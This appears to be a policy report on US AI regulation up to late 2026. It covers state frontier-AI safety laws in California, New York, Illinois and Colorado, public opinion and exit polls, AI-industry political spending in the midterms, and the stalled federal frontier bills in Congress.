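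Party control now affects what AI laws cover more than how many pass. Brennen reports that in the first half of 2026, 69 per cent of states under full Democratic control and 61 per cent of those under full Republican control passed at least one AI law. Only Democratic states passed frontier laws. Yet the Illinois House approved SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, so Republican legislators there did not generally oppose such a law. Democratic control seems to affect whether leaders bring a frontier bill to a vote more than who votes for it. It does not guarantee that the bill becomes law, however. Rhode Island is also under full Democratic control, but a frontier bill introduced there in 2025 did not become law.

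### How the text travelled

States also save effort by copying each other. The American Civil Liberties Union and a technology center at Brown University (ACLU and CNTR, 2026) used computational methods to analyze 1,804 state and federal bills and report that proposals often borrow and refine one another's language. For example, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three frontier laws nearly identical.

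Advocates carried the text of AI laws from state to state. The Secure AI Project, a non-profit, was an official sponsor of California's 2025 law, and its policy director helped to shape the Illinois bill the following year. The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. In the 2018–2022 data, having a neighbour with an AI law did not make a state significantly more likely to pass one, but this does not rule out copying among these three states, which do not border one another.

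### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement nine months earlier. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed the 10²⁶ threshold. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or very large damage, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

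Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. In August Wiener removed criminal penalties for false statements and a proposed state agency for frontier models, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

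The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in late August that 70 per cent of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, reported 28 per cent support in a poll whose question mentioned state bureaucrats and companies leaving California. The gap suggests that few people had a settled view of the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

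### SB 53, the successor Newsom signed

The experts' report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that whistleblowers have legal protection and that companies report incidents. In July Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* describes it as narrower than SB 1047, with simpler requirements for written safety plans.

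SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law bars retaliation against employees who report serious risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, while the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it. Shortly before the final votes, legislators deleted a requirement for yearly outside audits, although outside assessment was one of the experts' main recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

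OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor campaigned against it as it had against SB 1047. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. The final law grants only part of this request. California may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, but signing the European code does not make a developer compliant.

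### New York's bargain after the vote

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores sponsored with Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed in June 2025 and was closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its supporters cited a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed it. Technology trade groups and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it.

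Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then amend it, as governors of New York often do. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

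### Illinois adds audits

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic began on opposite sides. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans with liability for harm to children. SB 3444 would have let a developer comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly). OpenAI had asked Newsom for the same two options the year before, which is good evidence that the idea came from OpenAI.

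Both companies eventually supported SB 315, which includes neither the liability shield nor the protections for children. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives large developers much the same duties as they have in New York, including the 72-hour deadline. From January 2028, they must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and payment cannot depend on the findings. Fines are the same as in New York's amended law, and only the attorney general can seek them. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the approach to securities law, which relies more on disclosure than on telling companies what to do.

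TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The audit requirement passed anyway, but the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own plan, not whether the model is safe. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, pointed out that a company could follow its plan fully and still release something dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the accountability real but modest, and recommends that other states set standards for what an adequate plan contains.

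The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were no longer theoretical, citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting", an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model. These events may have contributed to the lopsided votes, but they do not explain the bill's text, most of which California had passed before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that assess AI systems. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. Auditors cannot review their own earlier work and must keep records for at least ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent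 AI Auditors* stresses that neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

According to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*, SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, said the bill put into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. Companies also stood to gain, because the 2025 version would have let developers use a certified audit as a defence in civil lawsuits, and an audit can still help reduce liability under the new laws. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes auditing organisations of this kind, in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of them. This probably reflects how the survey described the idea, because it is so unfamiliar.

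Newsom said recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards. Both bills predate the summer's intrusions, so the incidents could have helped them pass but did not inspire them. The incidents' effect is easier to see in the executive order he issued nine days later, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

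### Colorado's broad law

Colorado's SB 24-205, an act against discrimination by AI, came before these laws and was much broader than any of them. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It required developers of AI for important decisions, and businesses that used such AI, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess the AI's effects and notify the people concerned. The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation. Consumer and civil rights groups defended the law, while technology companies and many local businesses wanted it weakened.

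Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their 2025 session, so in August they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In December, Trump singled it out for criticism in his order against state AI laws. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a scaled-down law, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, so the original duties never applied to anyone.

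Colorado also had one-party Democratic control, a motivated sponsor and no federal law to compete with, so those advantages cannot guarantee that a law will last. The clearest difference from frontier laws is who had to comply. A frontier law applies to a handful of very large developers, while SB 24-205 applied to employers, landlords and lenders across the state, who could all complain to their legislators. Attempts to copy the law also failed. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that no state enacted a law as broad as Colorado's that year. Jacobson and colleagues offer another reason, arguing that cooperation between the parties on AI weakens once an issue becomes linked to a subject that one party already "owns", and discrimination is such a subject.

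### Public concern or terms that industry could accept

If states were legislating in response to public concern, strict provisions that voters supported should have survived. The provisions companies most disliked should have disappeared if companies were instead settling for rules they could accept.

| Bill | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Maximum fine: first violation | Maximum fine: later violations | Result |
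|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | 10% of the cost of training compute | 30% of that cost | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53 | No | $1 million | $1 million | Law, 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | $10 million | $30 million | Amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | $1 million | $3 million | Law, in force January 2027 |
| SB 315 | No | $1 million | $3 million | Law, mostly in force January 2028 |

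The changes favour the industry explanation. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, if the developer had spent $500 million on computing power for the model. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company subject to the main duties. Supporters of both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could cite polls showing large majorities in favour, but these did not save the strict clauses.

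But before it supported mild state laws, OpenAI urged the federal government in March 2025 to override state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reports. That summer the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws. In April 2026 an OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". By July the company was calling this "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urges states to pass laws that mirror one another and warns against "policy creep" beyond the common elements. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so his article shows what the company wanted and is not an independent account of why states acted.

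OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 therefore supports part of each explanation. The law probably added little burden for the company because it resembled two laws OpenAI already had to prepare for, and a uniform model might discourage harsher ones. But OpenAI would have had less reason to seek a model law if it had not expected states to regulate it. The law also lacks the liability shield OpenAI wanted. If developers alone had set the terms, SB 315 would probably have included the shield and might not have required audits.

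State politicians and advocates clearly put pressure on the companies, but it is harder to show that this pressure came from the public. Specialist groups did much of the documented work, and the polls mostly measured approval of proposals those groups had already written. Broad public support made it safe for legislators to vote yes but did not determine how strict the laws would be.

A stricter proposal would better test the two explanations. Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release, whereas Lehane argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. If a state required outside evaluation over the objections of the largest developers, and the requirement took effect intact, there would be a much stronger case that states act on public concern.

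## Support, salience and votes: polls and the 2026 midterm elections

Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI, but very few name it as the issue that matters most to them in an election. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of adults surveyed in June and July 2026 thought government had done too little to regulate AI. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters in the same weeks which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. The most common answers were economic, given by 29 per cent, while fewer than 4 per cent named AI.

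### What people agree to when no cost is mentioned

The Annenberg survey is one of the better polls because it used a probability sample, in which chance decides whom the pollsters approach, and asked nearly the same 1,300 people the same questions twice, four months apart. It asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said too little, and only 8 per cent of all adults said too much.

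In Wlezien's thermostat model, this question measures whether people want more regulation, not how strict they want the rules to be. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to halt the training of large models would both answer "too little".

The question also omits the rule's possible downsides, such as higher prices, lost jobs or delayed products. Respondents can reasonably say yes to any rule that seems to do some good, but a rule is worth having only if its benefits outweigh its downsides. As an invented example, suppose 68 people in 100 see some benefit in a rule, but 30 of them would not pay $10 a month for it. Then 68 per cent would support the rule if the question left out the price, and 38 per cent would if it mentioned a $10 rise in monthly bills. Good data on how far support for AI rules falls at a given price are hard to find.

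In February 2024 Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, in *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, gave 3,610 registered voters a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking their views. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that regulation would stifle innovation. Even so, 81 per cent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a test before use, and 77 per cent wanted government to be able to audit them. So support does not depend on people having heard only one side. But hearing that regulation could stifle innovation, or slow development, as the Quinnipiac question on safety standards mentioned, is a weaker test of support than being asked to pay for it. Most respondents would expect the burden of slower development to fall on developers.

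Wording can matter a great deal when opinion is less settled. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told registered voters that data centres power the internet services used for remote work, telehealth and streaming, then asked about building one in their community. Forty-nine per cent were in favour and 40 per cent against. The Annenberg survey, which gave no such description and offered a neutral option, found 14 per cent in favour and 61 per cent against. The samples also differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

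Agreement also weakens when pollsters ask who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, majorities wanted AI development to go more slowly, but 28 per cent of voters would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26 per cent to the states and 24 per cent to Congress. Legislators can see from these results that voters are uneasy, but they get little guidance on which bill to support.

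### How AI ranks against other issues

AI ranked even lower in polls taken closer to the election than in the July survey. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup poll in which the subject ranked tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change. Similarly, only 6 per cent of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI and data centres to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

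These rankings probably understate AI's importance to voters a little, because a voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may well answer "cost of living". Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but found that it had gained more in importance over the past year than any other issue.

Voters who did care about AI had trouble finding a party to vote for. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, about twice the share who said the same about economic policy. An April poll reported in Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans. That leaves only about 3 per cent for any other answer, so the poll mostly shows which party people pick when pressed.

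### What the exit polls asked

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In the national exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal attributes the combined 56 per cent to NBC. Voters could give this much weight to as many issues as they liked. About nine in ten gave it to corruption, and a similar share gave it to the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026).

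Voters in the exit poll also chose a single top issue. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's early results as 39 per cent for the economy, 32 for democracy, 14 for immigration, 8 for health care, 4 for foreign policy and 3 for crime. AI was not an option, so the results don't measure how many voters would have chosen it.

The "crucial" answers are more useful, because people gave them less freely. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports CNN's final figures for people who voted for Democratic House candidates. Sixty-two per cent of them called government corruption crucial and 59 per cent the cost of living, against 28 per cent for immigration enforcement and slightly under 30 per cent for AI data centres. For these voters, then, the subject ranked well below the leading concerns but about level with an issue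 that nobody would call marginal. (Among Republican House voters, nearly half called immigration enforcement crucial.)

However, the question combined AI and data centres. A farmer worried about his well, a parent worried about chatbots and a programmer worried about human extinction could all have answered that "AI and data centres" were crucial. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers how many voters were thinking about the risks of AI systems. News outlets added to the confusion by describing the results variously as about "AI and data centers" and "AI data centers".

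Voters may call an issue a major factor even if it did not change their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but those who did still predominantly voted Republican.

Some evidence points the other way. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (2026) polled 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25. The link remained after they controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show whether these respondents chose the Democrat because they opposed data centres, or adopted the candidate's view after they had already made their choice.

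In July, 42 per cent of registered voters told Daniller and colleagues that they thought of their vote as a vote against Trump, and in CNN's final data 98 per cent of Democratic House voters disapproved of him. The polls do not support the view of Aidan Yao, an investment strategist at Amundi, who told Reuters after the vote that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

### How many voters expect AI to do harm

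Reports of the exit polls differ on how many voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said so. CNN's final data, as reported by Scripps News, put the share at 65 per cent, but only among people who voted for Democratic House candidates. The state results quoted by the Cato Institute are lower than both.

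| Survey | Who answered | Share expecting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Adults, with "equal" as an option | 39% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Adults, with "equally positive and negative" as an option | 47% |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Registered voters, asked whether costs outweigh benefits | 57% |
| Exit poll, Mississippi | Voters | 55% |
| Exit poll, Texas | Voters | 56% |
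| Exit poll, Ohio | Voters | 58% |
| Exit poll, CNN's final data | Democratic House voters | 65% |
| Exit poll, as reported by Bloomberg | All voters | two-thirds |

The exit poll figures differ by more than chance can explain. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) describes a single survey of tens of thousands of people, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, which the firm SSRS conducted for several news organisations. CNN's figures also come from SSRS. If 65 per cent of Democratic voters expected harm, two-thirds of all voters could have expected it only if the rest were more pessimistic than the Democrats. Other polls found Democrats more pessimistic. In the Annenberg survey, for example, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected a negative impact. A national figure in the high fifties fits the state results much better than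 two-thirds does. Bloomberg's number may be an early result, or the Democratic figure applied by mistake to all voters.

The lower figures in the table are lower mostly because those polls offered a middle answer. Thirty-five per cent of Annenberg's respondents chose "equal", as did 27 per cent of YouGov's (2026). NBC News's March poll asked people to weigh drawbacks against benefits, and 57 per cent said the drawbacks were greater (The Washington Times, 2026). So 40 to 50 per cent of Americans seem to expect harm even when they can choose a middle answer, and about another 10 per cent lean that way when they have to pick a side.

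### Votes on data centres

On election day, voters in dozens of places decided whether to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI systems run. The Free Press Journal cites a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. A third tracker listed 33 measures as passed or leading late on election night and about a dozen as still uncounted, which implies a total of around 45. The counts probably differ in what they include, since the measures ranged from outright bans and temporary moratoriums to limits on energy use, compulsory votes before construction and non-binding advisory questions.

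Most of the others are binding laws that voters passed directly. No committee chair or governor could hold them up, and a company that wanted to stop one had to persuade the town's voters. This is the clearest case in American AI policy of mass opinion producing rules. The votes also partly meet the objection about hidden costs. In CBS News polling earlier in the year, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt, so many of those who voted for restrictions presumably knew they were giving up money.

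The rules concern power, water and land, though, and do not restrict what a developer may train or release. Opponents' reasons are consistent with this focus. When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry.

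The Annenberg panel gives better evidence that the two kinds of concern are separate. Between its two waves, opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.9 to 16.6. The share who wanted more regulation of AI rose by only 2.5 points, within the margin of error, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly. At any one time, people who distrust AI are more likely to oppose data centres, as CBS News found. But the sharp rise in opposition during 2026 did not come from growing fear of AI itself, which should have raised the other two figures as well.

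Measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so they are likely to succeed. The 40 wins in 41 contests are therefore weak evidence of national opinion, although campaigners sometimes cite them as a national verdict. Statewide races are a broader test but harder to interpret. Democrats who had campaigned partly on pausing data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party had not held for decades, but Democrats were winning in many unlikely places that year.

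### What the AI money bought

Two political groups with money from the AI industry spent heavily on opposite sides of the elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal rules that would replace state ones, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026).

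| Group | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected to Congress | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races uncalled | 85% |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's report, published within days of the vote. One of the two uncalled races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future's candidate, Cindy Hyde-Smith, has since lost. The group's final total is therefore 41 or 42, depending on the other race.

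An 85 per cent win rate looks impressive, but many of those candidates were in safe seats. The useful quantity is the number of wins beyond those the group's candidates would have had anyway:

Added wins = actual wins − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here each p is the chance that one candidate would have won without the money. Suppose 40 of the 48 had a 97 per cent chance and the other eight had a 50 per cent chance. The expected number of wins without the money is then 38.8 + 4, or about 43. These probabilities are made up, but they show how a group could report a record like Leading the Future's without having affected any race. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future took as its model, backed winners in 52 of 61 races in 2024, also 85 per cent. In South Carolina, where the money might have mattered, Leading the Future put more than $4.1 million behind the Republican Senate candidate,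 who lost.

Winning candidates also may not support the policies their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First's winners had clearer records. They include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write the California and Colorado laws.

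The race that both groups fought hardest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost it after Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, so one-sided outside spending does not explain his loss. Many people in politics took the result as a warning about regulating AI, but the early attacks on Bores were not about AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes messages about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores said he had left because of that work. Votes cast against him over ICE would not show what those voters thought about AI safety.

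Leading the Future's advertisements were generally about immigration or the economy rather than AI, which suggests that its strategists did not expect voters to reward a candidate for opposing regulation. The group also lost support because of its victory over Bores. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million, and in October the group's only named Democratic funder said he would give no more.

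The money may still have influenced legislators it never targeted. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, said in February that members of both parties were scared of another Fairshake. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, argued after the election that legislators would now fear voters more than the industry's spending. Both men work for groups with a stake in the answer. Any such effect should show up in which members are willing to sponsor strict AI bills in 2027, not in the win rates.

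## Why majority support has not produced a federal frontier AI law

The new Democratic majorities do not take office until January 2027, but the outgoing Congress had a frontier AI bill before it for the last five months of 2026. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and its main duties resemble the compulsory safety standards and audits that large majorities favour in polls.

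The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish the capabilities and risks of each new model. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

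### Where a bill can stop

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of early September. Two other House bills on frontier AI went wholly or partly to different committees. Which committee gets a bill depends partly on the agency it would put in charge, and these two would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

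| Bill | Main requirement | Agency in charge | Latest known stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Commerce Department | In committee; sponsor outlined a rewrite on 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut a system down | Homeland Security Department | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release, usually for 30 days | National Security Agency and Commerce Department | Introduced 10 November; in the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
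| Warner's bill | Technical standards; access to models 45 days before release | New safety board in the Commerce Department | Cruz blocked a vote on 29 September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Testing for severe risks, including loss of control | Energy Department | Short of the support needed for a floor vote in September |
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Not published by late September | Not known | Under negotiation in late September |

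Any of these that has not become law by 3 January 2027 expires with the old Congress.

In November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI. In a letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was acting too slowly. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, wanted a joint House-Senate committee and promised basic safety legislation within 100 days. But Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who expect to chair committees in January, did not endorse Hickenlooper's idea, and Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chairman, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chuck Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen on 1 December, had not taken a position on the proposal. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some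 incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar House panel.

A new committee might not have made much difference. Van Hollen's version would have left lawmaking to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). The new committee could have gathered evidence and kept AI in the news, but a bill would still have had to pass every existing veto point.

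The next obstacle is that party leaders control the floor schedule. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make America lose its lead over China. The FRONTIER Act contains no moratorium. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also found that no bill had a critical mass of support. House members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes if 218 of them sign a petition. The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors in early September, so its supporters were far from being able to force a vote and find out whether Johnson was the only obstacle.

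Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. A sponsor can avoid that vote by asking for unanimous consent, as Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, did on 29 September for his AI safety board. Cruz blocked the request by objecting, as Cory Booker had done to Cruz's own deepfake bill in 2024. Cruz said Congress should not legislate hastily or "in a closed manner". He had a point, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number or a hearing. Cruz also said he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By late November he was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress.

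The Senate's 60-vote threshold can stop even a bill that passed the House almost unanimously. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which asks state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). That was presumably a vote to end debate, since 57 votes would have been enough to pass the bill. The threshold helped Democrats in this case, although they usually want stricter rules on the industry than Republicans do.

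Finally, the president has to sign. No frontier bill has reached Trump, but leaders of his party have little reason to spend floor time on one he might veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members in January. They will need four Senate Republicans to end debate. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

### Quiet politics and gun background checks

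These procedures explain how a bill can fail, but leaders sometimes clear the way for bills they think voters care about. In a 2011 book, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper used the term "quiet politics" for decisions on technical questions that few voters follow. He studied rules on company takeovers and executive pay in several countries and argued that business usually prevails on such questions because politicians defer to managers' expertise, journalists seldom look closely, and lobbyists meet little organised opposition. Business loses much of this advantage when an issue becomes prominent, because politicians then have to worry about voters.

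Congress's treatment of data centres fits this account. Data centres affect electricity bills, and their local opponents are well organised. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Frontier safety bills, which are harder for most voters to judge, did not get that far. But the data-centre bills may also have moved faster because they require less of AI companies.

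Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) make a similar argument about Schumer's closed forums of 2023 in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They argue that company executives had extraordinary access, and that without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed. Secrecy may have helped the companies, but the public Senate hearing in May 2023 did not lead to a frontier law either.

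Quiet politics also does not fully explain the outcome, because much of the industry wanted a federal law, provided it overrode state laws, and failed to get one. If business had prevailed, Congress would have passed a mild national standard by now. Instead, industry and its critics have each blocked the other's preferred bill without managing to pass their own.

American gun policy shows that a popular proposal can fail even when it has wide public attention. For years, polls have found that about nine in ten Americans support background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for an amendment extending checks to sales at gun shows and online, but it failed because it needed 60 votes. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them. In 2022,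 after another school massacre, Congress passed a narrower law with extra checks on buyers under 21.

Gun owners who oppose new laws are more likely than supporters to choose a candidate on that issue alone. Support for background checks was also weaker than the polls suggested. In 2016, Maine voters rejected a measure to require them for most private gun sales, and Nevada voters approved a similar one by less than a percentage point.

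The comparison with gun control should worry supporters of AI rules, because few voters rank AI as their top issue and no state has yet held a referendum on a frontier safety law. However, opponents of AI rules don't have millions of supporters who might vote a senator out, as gun owners might. They rely on money, expertise and access to party leaders. A change in party leadership could therefore matter more for AI than it has for guns.

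### The fight over state laws

Potential supporters of a federal law have been divided since 2025 over preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Because the bill used a special budget procedure, the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate, not 60 votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

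The margin makes the opposition look firmer than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted to remove the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. Once its defeat was certain, the other Republicans had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz, its main Senate champion, voted against it. Two days earlier he had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who then changed her mind and led the effort to remove the moratorium.

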